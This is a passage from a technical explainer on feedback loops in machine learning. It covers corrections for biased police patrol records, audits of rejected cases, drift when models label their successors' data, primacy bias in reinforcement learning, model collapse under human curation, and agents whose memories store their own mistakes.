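Ensign and colleagues correct the bias in the urn model by giving less weight to records from places that police visit often. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in North and 10 in South, and see a crime on one day in five in each district. The file gains 18 records for North and 2 for South. The correction keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. It keeps a tenth of North's records and nine-tenths of South's, an average of 1.8 for each, so the false difference disappears. When the researchers filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct split instead of drifting away from it. A city could filter its records like this without access to the vendor's code.

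The filter's drawback is that it discards data, more than 80% of the records in the example. A supervisor could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 20 for both districts. But South's figure would then rest on two crimes, and a third would raise it by half. The correction also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice a crime in either district. If they search harder in North, the correction leaves that bias in place. If no patrol ever goes to South, there are no records from South to reweight.

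*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) cites earlier work showing that a fixed cutoff can leave later policies worse than they could have been. To avoid this, someone has to let through a few cases that the cutoff would reject, such as loan applicants a lender would normally turn down. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses AI systems where one component decides which candidate actions to carry out. It recommends auditing suppressed candidates at a known rate that does not depend on their scores. Auditing only the candidates that nearly passed would leave the lowest-scoring ones unexamined.

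Suppose a bank's model rejects 9,000 applicants, and the bank audits it by lending to a random 1% of them. If all 90 repay, the mistake is obvious within one round, and the bank can retrain the model with each audited loan counting for 100 rejected applicants. If the model was right and 30% default, the audit produces 27 bad loans, which harm both the bank and the borrowers. A small audit can also miss small groups. If the model misjudges only one in every 1,000 rejected applicants, there is about a 9% chance that the audit includes any of them.

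Where that is unacceptable, Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the bank instead estimate a range for how likely each rejected applicant was to repay, and train the next model for the worst case within those ranges. In one round of training, the gap between this model and one trained on everybody's outcomes is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected and the width of the ranges. In lending simulations, the method came close to training on complete data. But a bank that knows nothing about the people it rejects can only use a range from 0 to 100%, which makes the limit on the gap weak.

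Auditing is much easier when the rejected cases are texts or programs, because reading a rejected solution harms nobody. Suppose the judge that passed 95% of correct solutions in its usual style and 85% of those in another receives 100 correct solutions, 20 of them in the other style. It wrongly rejects four in its usual style and three in the other. A teacher who reads only the training file sees only correct work and misses these errors. A teacher who reads the rejected solutions can see that the rarer style makes up three of the seven wrongly rejected, more than twice its share of the correct ones. The main drawback is the time it takes to find those seven, because the teacher also has to read the solutions that were rightly rejected.

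### When a model labels its successor's data

A bias can also enter the retained data through a model's own output. Suppose a photo website tags pictures automatically. Some users accept the tags, others write their own, and the developers later collect all the photos and tags to train the next version of the tagging model. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this arrangement in *Data Feedback Loops*. They start with examples labeled by people. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k* more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far, with none of the model's labels filtered out.

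Whether a bias grows or stays stable depends on how closely the model's labels match the proportions in its training data. For example, a set of hospital photos might show women of whom two-thirds are nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the photos to tell them apart. A classifier that maximizes accuracy will label every woman a nurse. When those labels enter the next training set, the share of nurses rises above two-thirds. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" keeps the proportion stable. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the proportions in the model's output stay within some small error δ of those in its training data, whatever labels those data contain.

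They prove that the model's output can then never drift further from the human-labeled proportions than

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

To derive the bound, suppose the model's output ends up a distance *B* from the human proportions. In the long run, a fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the data comes from models and the rest from people, so the data are off by *Bk*/(*m* + *k*). Training adds at most δ to this error. So *B* is at most *Bk*/(*m* + *k*) + δ, which rearranges to the bound. If models supply half of the new labels, *B* is at most 2δ, and if they supply 80%, it is at most 5δ. The new human labels are anchor data (data from outside the loop that enter in every round), and without them *B* has no limit.

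The experiments followed the bound in two of three cases. In an image set where half of the pictures were dogs, a classifier's share of "dog" labels rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Accuracy improved at the same time because the training set was growing, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the drift.

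Gender labels drifted much further. In activity categories where about 70% of the pictures showed women, Taori and Hashimoto's first model already labeled 90% of the people as female, an error so large that the bound allowed anything up to 100%. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. In categories where most pictures showed men, the share of people the model labeled male rose. More human labels made little difference here because most of the error came from the first round of training.

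In the third experiment, a small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences from a collection that included toxic ones, and models supplied 80% of the new text. The results depended on how the model chose its words. With random sampling from the likelier words, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence as a whole, it fell to 11.5%. Many developers would welcome that fall, but it moved the output further from the human text, since people's own completions were toxic 23% of the time. Beam search also raised the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the estimated bound allowed. With random sampling, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

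Taori and Hashimoto stabilized beam search by training the model five times as long on the same data, so that it reproduced the data's proportions more closely. The final number of quotation marks fell to 0.8. However, the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, compared with 11% before.

A supervisor therefore has two main controls. The first is to buy more human labels. With 5,000 new examples per round, reducing the models' share from 80% to half means paying for 2,500 human labels instead of 1,000. The second is to let the model sample its answers instead of always choosing the most likely one. Sampling keeps the collection balanced but gets more individual pictures wrong. For the ambiguous hospital photos, it is right only 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9), while always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the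 time.

The guarantee covers only drift away from the human labels, so any bias in those labels stays. It also assumes that people label a random sample of cases, and the lending example from Valdrighi and colleagues shows what can happen otherwise. Every outcome in the file was genuine, but the model's decisions had determined whose outcomes were collected, and retraining still ended as far from the right answer as the model allowed. A thousand human labels are a good anchor only if they include the kinds of case that the system would have left out. The guarantee also doesn't cover model collapse, or a loop in which people select the model's best outputs.

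### Early experience that weighs too much

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Many such agents store their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. Even if every stored step is equally likely to be drawn each time, the early steps, collected when the agent had learned almost nothing, are drawn more often in total because they have been in the buffer longer. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (Kang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected number of draws for step *t* in a run of *N* steps is roughly proportional to ln(*N*/*t*). In a run of a million steps, the agent trains on step 1,000 about ten times as often as on step 500,000.

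In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested how much training heavily on early data can harm an agent. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million more steps. No practical system would train like that, but an agent that made a more realistic nine updates per step also performed poorly.

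The researchers then gave the failed agent's buffer to a new, untrained copy of the agent, and the copy learned quickly. The stored data were good enough, and the fault lay in the old network's weights. In the patrol example, by contrast, a new model trained on the same file would send the police to the same district. Training a fresh copy on the old data is therefore a useful test for a supervisor, though it requires a second training run. The supervisor can keep the data if the copy does well, but if it fails in the same way, the data may be at fault, and somebody has to collect the missing cases.

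As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting the network's last few layers, or all of a small network, to random values while keeping the buffer. On a set of 26 Atari games, resets raised the average of the middle half of results from 0.38 to 0.48 on a normalized scale. On simulated robot tasks, they raised the same average from 501 to 656 for one learning method and from 569 to 762 for another. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps, so an agent controlling real equipment would need a substitute in the meantime. On a task where the agent already did well, resets caused these drops with no real benefit. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

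Resets do not change how often the agent trains on early steps. Kang and colleagues therefore also reduce the weight of each step as it ages. Letting the weight shrink toward zero in effect gave the agent a smaller buffer, which could lower its final performance, so they set a minimum weight. On two tasks, resets combined with this decay and a network that grew during training scored 53% and 27% higher than resets alone. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the decay and how much from the larger network.

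Early data may not be the main cause of the problem. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* traces much of the failure to overestimation, where the agent predicts far too much future reward early in training. It also shows that agents can keep learning without resets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats primacy bias as one cause of a broader loss of the ability to learn, and lists changing the network's design and continually renewing its parts as alternatives to resets. Resets can help under any of these explanations, so their success doesn't show which one is right.

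### Early leaders in a population of programs

In an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve, an early leader can fill the population with its descendants before other ideas have had time to improve. Suppose there are 100 programs, and the leader and its descendants each leave one and a half times as many offspring as any other program. The ratio of the leader's family to the other programs then grows by half each round. The family makes up most of the population after 12 rounds and about 99% after 23.

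Variety shrinks even when all the programs are equally good. If each new program's parent is chosen at random, some families die out by chance in every round and can't return. In a population that stays at 100, the probability that two randomly chosen programs descend from different founders halves about every 69 rounds. A population of fixed size has to delete old programs to make room for new ones, whereas the patrol urn keeps every old record, so South never disappears from the file.

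The loss matters most for ideas that score badly at first, like the travel website's design that needed a lower learning rate. A system that ranked programs by their first score might have deleted that design before anyone lowered the rate. The surviving programs would then all seem to support the leading program's approach, because the record would contain no well-tuned version of the alternative.

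A common remedy is to divide the population into separate groups, often called islands, that breed only within themselves. With five groups of 20, an early leader can take over its own group, but the other four continue with their own families. From time to time, the system copies a good program from one group to another or restarts the weakest group. The protection comes from differences between groups. Within each group, variety disappears faster than it would in one large population, because chance has more effect on 20 programs than on 100.

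Keeping the groups separate uses extra computing time. Four-fifths of the search keeps working on ideas that currently look worse, and several groups may have to discover the same improvement independently. Copying programs between groups more often reduces this waste, but it also lets the leading program's family spread, and with copying in every round the groups behave almost like a single population. A supervisor can also stop a dominant program from becoming a parent, as EvoMaestro's *Ban* control allows, or bring back an old program from an archive. Storing deleted programs is easy, but deciding which ones deserve another few hundred rounds is harder because they were scored before anyone had tried to improve them.

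## Does human filtering stop a model that trains on its own output from getting worse?

A model that trains only on samples of its own output can lose variety by chance, much as a population of programs can lose whole families even when all the programs are equally good. If a rare kind of answer happens to be missing from one round's samples, the next model doesn't train on it. This loss of variety is one form of model collapse. A person who picks out the good samples can remove many errors, but those choices also affect what the model becomes.

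### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest example is a model that is just a bell curve, defined by its average and variance (the average squared distance from that average). In each round, the current curve produces *n* random numbers, and the next model is the bell curve that fits them best.

Suppose the current variance is *V*. The samples' expected squared distance from the current average is also *V*. But the new curve measures distance from the samples' own average, which fits them better. That average misses the old one by an expected squared distance of *V*/*n*, and the new variance falls short by the same amount:

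expected new variance = *V* − *V*/*n* = *V*(1 − 1/*n*).

With *n* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. Variety in the population of 100 programs shrank at the same rate.

Most individual runs do worse than this. A few runs gain variance by chance and raise the average, while the typical run keeps only about 13% of its variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be judged by single runs, because developers train one model and cannot average over many.

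Statisticians often correct the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance of a run goes to zero with probability one. After 100 rounds, the typical run has about 36% of its original variance left, and a small number of runs with very high variance keep the average from falling.

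Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They tested a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text. Each generation continued passages from the original articles, and the next generation trained on those continuations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

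When each round included a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data. The models generated text with beam search, which may explain part of the decline, since it had made text more repetitive in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Penalizing repetition did not help and doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text.

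### Keeping the old data

Each round of the bell-curve loop discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead kept the original data and added each new batch to it. The error on real data then stayed below a fixed limit.

The error in the average shows why. Each batch of *n* samples adds a new random error with an expected square of about *V*/*n*. If every batch replaces the last, these errors pile up, and after *k* rounds the total is *k* times *V*/*n*. If the batches go into a pool, the batch from round *k* makes up only 1/*k* of the pool and moves the pooled average by 1/*k* of its own error. The total is then

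(*V*/*n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *V*/*n*. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend this limit to a wider class of statistical models. Variety survives as well. With *n* = 100, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, although only 1% of the pool is real after 100 rounds. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a precise criterion for when refitted bell curves can avoid collapse as the real share goes to zero.

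Although the error is limited and the model has stopped getting worse, it has gained nothing from the 99 additional batches of data. If all 100 batches had been real, the expected squared error would have fallen to a hundredth of *V*/*n*, more than 160 times lower than in the mixed pool.

### Why researchers disagree about the danger

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they find that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving.

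Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays finite over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows, when part of the data comes from a distribution that differs from the real one. Suppose 1% of a dataset comes from a model whose average is off by half a unit. The pooled average is then off by 0.005, and adding more data of the same mixture does not reduce this error. With 1,000 examples of variance 1, nobody would notice it, because the typical chance error is about 0.03. With a million examples, the chance error is only 0.001, and the fixed error is five times as large.

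Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one case, two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then leveling off. The group that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

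The definition matters even for the bell curve. If the fit divides by *n* − 1, the average drifts ever further from its starting point, and the expected squared error grows without limit. If it divides by *n*, the curve narrows so quickly that the average soon moves only in tiny steps, and the expected squared error stays bounded. Both versions lose variety, but only the first meets the definition that requires unlimited error.

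Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, because developers don't delete the internet after training a model. They calculate that if each new dataset is copied at random from the last one, the number of rounds before only one kind of item remains grows with the size of the dataset. For datasets the size of the web, it would take trillions of models. Schaeffer and his coauthor Sanmi Koyejo also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are partly defending their own earlier result. Schaeffer's group still expects models to lose rare material and says that nobody knows how much or how fast. Rare items can disappear long before common ones. An answer that makes up 1% of a model's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

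Other damage can appear early. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained image generators, replacing the training data each round. Starting from 32,768 real photographs, the first models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy images from their training sets. The overall spread of the images changed little, but they had gathered into many tight clusters, which made them easier to memorize. Choosing a more varied subset for each round slowed the shift from creating new images to copying.

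The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of training at larger scale. Web text rephrased by a model did no harm at foreseeable scales, while textbook-style synthetic text often made the new model worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as generally irreversible. That applies to a closed loop, which cannot recover a kind of answer it has lost, but not to a developer who has kept the original data and can retrain. For that developer, the more realistic dangers are losing rare cases and gaining less from additional data.

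### What a human choice does to the loop

None of these results involves a person choosing what the model learns from, but people often make that choice. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The training dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on its own output after people have selected it in this way.

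Suppose the model produces *K* candidates, and a person picks one with a probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is the candidate's reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. To find the chance of picking a particular output *x*, divide e^*r*(*x*) by the sum of e^*r* over all the candidates. If *K* is large, that sum is close to *K* times the model's average value of e^*r*. Since *x* also has *K* chances to appear among the candidates, the *K*s cancel. After training on the chosen outputs, the model produces *x* with probability

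*p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) = *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) × e^*r*(*x*) / (average of e^*r*).

The average is the same for every output, so each round multiplies the odds between two outputs by e^(difference in reward).

Suppose a model writes in two equally common styles, and the reward for one is higher by 0.1. The favored style would win 52.5% of the votes in a direct comparison, and distinguishing that lead from a tie with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 votes. Yet after 10 rounds, the odds of the favored style have grown by a factor of e, and it makes up 73% of the output. After 50 rounds, it makes up more than 99%. A loop that kept only winning answers could amplify the preference for length in RSI Arena in the same way.

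Offering fewer candidates slows this down but doesn't change the end result. With two candidates, a small preference spreads about half as fast, and with four, about three-quarters as fast. Ferbach and colleagues also show that, with many candidates, *t* rounds of choosing have the same effect as one round of training on human preferences with a penalty weight of 1/*t*. Ten rounds of mild selection therefore change a model as much as a single round with a weak penalty of λ = 0.1.

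They prove that the loop eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward, and that outputs tied for the highest keep their original proportions relative to one another. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a model that learns their distribution exactly. In a real loop, chance would also remove variety among the tied outputs, just as it narrows the bell curve.

In experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats, the model generated 50,000 images in each round and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward favored airplanes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. When the reward was instead a classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some of them. A reviewer who prefers clear pictures could therefore shift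 the subject matter without meaning to.

### Mixing in anchor data

Anchor data from outside the loop can stop this drift before one style takes over. Suppose a share *s* of each training set consists of anchor data in which the two styles are equally common, and the rest consists of chosen outputs. If *p* is the favored style's share and *a* = e^(difference in reward), the model settles where

*p* = *s*/2 + (1 − *s*) × *pa*/(*pa* + 1 − *p*).

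When half the data is anchor data and the difference is 0.1, the solution is about 52.5%. The same equation gives the other results in the table. The last column of the table uses the stronger preference of the hurried readers, 64% of whom chose the digit trick.

| Anchor data in each round | Favored style's final share if it wins 52.5% of votes | Final share if it wins 64% of votes |
|---|---|---|
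| 50% | 52.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 69% | 89% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

A little anchor data keeps one kind of output from taking over completely, but keeping the mix near its original balance takes a lot. In their confidence test, Ferbach and colleagues mixed two parts real photographs with one part chosen images. The classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. Their general limit on how far a model can drift applies only when chosen outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, where *K* is the number of options in each choice. For a choice among four pictures, that means less than a quarter.

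### A verifier with a mistaken belief

People can also filter by accepting or rejecting each output on its own. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for linear regression, in which a model estimates unknown quantities from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of those quantities and rejects any sample too far from what that estimate predicts.

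The same verifier can improve a poor model and make a good one worse. For example, suppose a model estimates a number whose true value is 10, but the verifier believes it is 11. A poor model with an estimate of 14 produces numbers scattered around 14. The verifier rejects more of the high ones than the low ones, so the average of the accepted numbers is closer to 11, and the next model, trained on them, moves that way. After many rounds, the estimate approaches 11 and the error falls from 4 to about 1. A good model that starts at 10.2 also approaches 11, so its error grows from 0.2 to about 1.

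The early rounds can be misleading. Suppose a third model starts at 8, and each round halves its distance from 11. Its next estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and 10.8. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises toward 1. A supervisor who stopped testing after the second round would conclude that the filter worked.

Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the verifier's belief if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint. Without a verifier, more synthetic data can limit the random error, but nothing moves the model toward the truth. The filter improves a model by adding outside information, so the result depends on how good that information is.

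They tested this on handwritten digits, starting with an image generator trained on only 500 real images. In each round, a separate network, the verifier, kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model had an FID of 21.17 (FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better). A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, the generator became much worse over the rounds. But the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator was learning indirectly from data it had never seen. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and weak ones could make the generator worse.

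In a second experiment, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles. The researchers kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Over 15 rounds, the model's score on new articles rose and then leveled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting point. The model was always summarizing real articles, which is probably why the score did not collapse.

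These results are encouraging for filtering with a good reference, but no person judged any output in either experiment. A reviewer without a reference summary might prefer a fluent summary to an accurate one, and the theory implies that the model would then shift toward favoring fluency over accuracy.

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyzed a verifier with access to the exact error of every sample. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, as is common to save computing, a stricter threshold first lowered the prediction error and then raised it, because too few samples remained. Some randomness in the generated answers also helped. If a model's answers hardly vary, the verifier tends to accept those the model already fits well, and training on them improves the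 model little.

### Reviewers who want different things

The cases so far involve a single reward or belief, but reviewers often disagree. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which each choice follows one preference with probability *q* and a second preference otherwise. Under certain conditions, the model keeps producing outputs that suit each preference, even without anchor data.

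The conditions are demanding. Each choice must include many candidates, and each new model must exactly reproduce the distribution of chosen outputs. No output can rate near the top under both preferences, and the starting model must already produce outputs that rate near the top under each. All other outputs must become less likely in every round. If the top outputs under each preference also have a low enough reward under the other, the final shares approach *q* and 1 − *q*.

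The strength of the preferences matters a great deal. Take two styles and two groups of readers with equally strong, opposite preferences. If *a* = e^(difference in reward), solving the update rule gives the first group's style a final share of

(*q*(1 + *a*) − 1) / (*a* − 1).

A result above 1 means that the style takes over completely, and a result below 0 means that it disappears. Suppose the first group is the majority and makes 60% of the choices. If 95% of each group would vote for their own style in a direct comparison, the majority's style settles at about 61%. If only 64% would, it settles at 86%. At 52.5%, the majority's style takes over, because the minority's preference for its own style is too weak to preserve it. In general, the minority's style survives only if the majority's share of the choices is smaller than the share of each group that would vote for its own style.

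Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that one preference can easily dominate. Each reward favored a particular class of image. The table expresses the measured variety as the number of equally common classes that would produce it.

| How the preferences shared the choices | Equivalent number of classes | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One preference | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 70/30 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
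| Two, split 60/40 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split equally | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Five, split equally | 5.4 | 35.9 |

A preference that decided 30% of the choices did almost nothing to preserve variety, although in theory a minority of that size could survive if the preferences were strong enough. In a separate test with artificial data, two preferences with similar favorites also led the model to a narrow compromise. Falahati and colleagues tested GPT-2 with two target lengths as the preferences. The model's answers stayed more varied in length when the targets were further apart.

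A mixed group of reviewers can therefore slow the narrowing, but it doesn't make the output more accurate. If some reviewers strongly prefer the digit trick, the loop may preserve it along with sound working. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a style will survive if nobody ranks it near the top, even if everyone finds it acceptable.

### What each remedy can repair

A filter can remove errors that the reviewer recognizes, and it can make a poor model much better. But it also makes the model drift toward the reviewer's preferences, in addition to the drift that happens by chance. Unlike a filter, anchor data can restore an answer that the model has stopped producing, because the human examples in the next round may still include it.

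Anchor data also bring back human mistakes. Without them, a checker that passes 5% of trick solutions and 90% of sound ones gradually removes the digit trick. But if 10% of human-written solutions use the trick, and unchecked human solutions make up half of every training set, at least about 5% of the training set will always use it. Running the human solutions through the same checker would reduce that minimum to about 0.3%, but mistakes the checker misses would then remain in the anchor data too. A developer could avoid some of these shared errors by having different people check the human examples and the model's output.

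A model can also benefit from another model's anchor data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes groups of models that train on one another's output. A model that sees only synthetic data can avoid collapse if those data come from stable sources, but an unstable model can spread collapse to models that learn from it, directly or through other models. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) find that such a network is stable when the weight of synthetic data is small enough. How small depends on which models learn from which. Sharing data also makes the models more alike, which makes them less useful as checks on one another.

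All of this depends on knowing which data came from people. Developers can safely reuse text collected before AI writing became common, but it contains nothing about later events or new ways of working. Newer text covers these, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to track model-written text at the scale of the web. A company that wants fresh anchor data may therefore have to pay people to produce it and record how they do so.

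## What happens when an agent's memory stores its own mistakes?

An agent with a text memory can learn from experience without retraining. A mistake in one task can therefore affect the next one within minutes.

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory: attempts stored as they happened, corrected or annotated attempts, and general rules drawn from comparing several attempts. The software typically converts a new task's description into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for earlier tasks. It adds the few closest entries to the model's input before the model acts. The software then stores the new attempt and its outcome, and the agent may write new rules from what it has stored.

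### How a deleted rule comes back

Suppose a homework agent uses the digit trick to reduce 16/64. The result matches the answer key, so the agent stores the attempt with the rule "strike out matching digits". It later retrieves the rule for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, where the trick also happens to work. The trick fails on most other fractions, but if the agent stores only its successes, its memory will contain four successes and no failures.

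A supervisor finds the rule and deletes it, but the four attempts remain, each with a correct answer. The next time the agent looks for lessons in its work on fractions, it may well notice the same pattern and write the rule again, perhaps in words that a search for the old text would miss.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They divide the chance of it happening in one round of rule-writing into three parts. With probability *q*, the agent draws on at least one attempt made while a bad rule was in its input. Given that, it writes another bad rule with probability α, and the new rule enters the memory with probability η. The chance that a bad rule returns by this route is

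*q* × α × η.

If the three values are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance is 10% per round. Over ten independent rounds with the same values, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 65%. A supervisor can stop the process by reducing any of the three values to zero, for example by withholding every attempt made under the old rule. The formula covers a single round, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that errors must multiply over time.

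### How closely agents copy what they retrieve

A stored mistake matters only if the agent follows it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, using the small model GPT-4o-mini for most experiments. The first agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, retrieving four earlier cases for each question. The second planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic scenes, retrieving one earlier case for each scene. The third identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic, retrieving three earlier cases for each sample.

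The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. That alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar answers. In a more informative test, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored paths with the correct ones and left everything else unchanged, and performance improved at once. When the agent stored all its attempts, it fell further behind this error-free version as the run continued. In another test, they added random errors to the starting memory, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

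Xiong and colleagues then compared ways of deciding what to store. The automatic judge was a language model, except for the hospital agent, where it was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The other judge, which was supposed to represent a careful person, was software that compared each result with the known answer. The last two rows of the table add a deletion rule, which removes an entry after about five uses if the tasks that used it went badly on average.

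| What the agent stores | Hospital records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts the automatic judge passes | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Automatic judge, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
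| Known answer, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing every new entry was worse than storing none, most clearly for the hospital and driving agents. Deletion helped all three agents when the judge was reliable. With the automatic judge, deletion made two of them worse, and the network agent scored seven points lower than it had with the original examples. A weak judge does harm both by letting in bad entries and by later removing good ones.

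The size of the memory mattered much less than the quality of its entries. Deleting entries that the hospital agent had not used recently cut the total from 1,012 to 302 without lowering the agent's accuracy.

The simulated person never gets tired or makes a mistake, so a real reviewer would probably do worse. But for the hospital and network agents, the simulated person checked only whether the output contained the right answer, so it would still accept 16/64 reduced to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s.

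Agents seem to follow stored attempts much more closely than stored rules. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four agent systems. Replacing the retrieved attempts with irrelevant ones sharply reduced success on most tasks. Replacing the rules with irrelevant text, or even symbols such as "%$#&", usually made little difference. In a system that stored only rules, removing them lowered success, but replacing their content with symbols barely affected it. The researchers attribute this partly to the rules being too vague to guide any particular action. If the homework agent behaves the same way, a supervisor who deletes the rule but keeps the four attempts has removed the part that influences the agent less.

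### Attempts, rules or both

Wang and colleagues compared four memory designs. In the first three, an agent stores its attempts, the rules it inferred, or both. In the fourth, which they call Anti-Persistence, the agent stores only attempts and outcomes, writes new guidance for each task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterward.

For each task, the Anti-Persistence agent chooses whether to read similar attempts as they are, extract useful actions from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or write warnings based on failures. It favors the option that has worked best on the ten most similar tasks in its log, with a small penalty for the extra model call needed to write guidance. An option used *n* times in those ten tasks also gets a bonus of 0.5 × √(ln 10 / *n*), which is 0.54 after two uses and 0.38 after four, so the agent keeps trying options it has used less.

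The tests covered simulated household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent had ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not trained on. The table gives final success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | No memory | Attempts | Rules | Both | Guidance rebuilt and discarded |
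|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
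| Gemma-4-31B, chores | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
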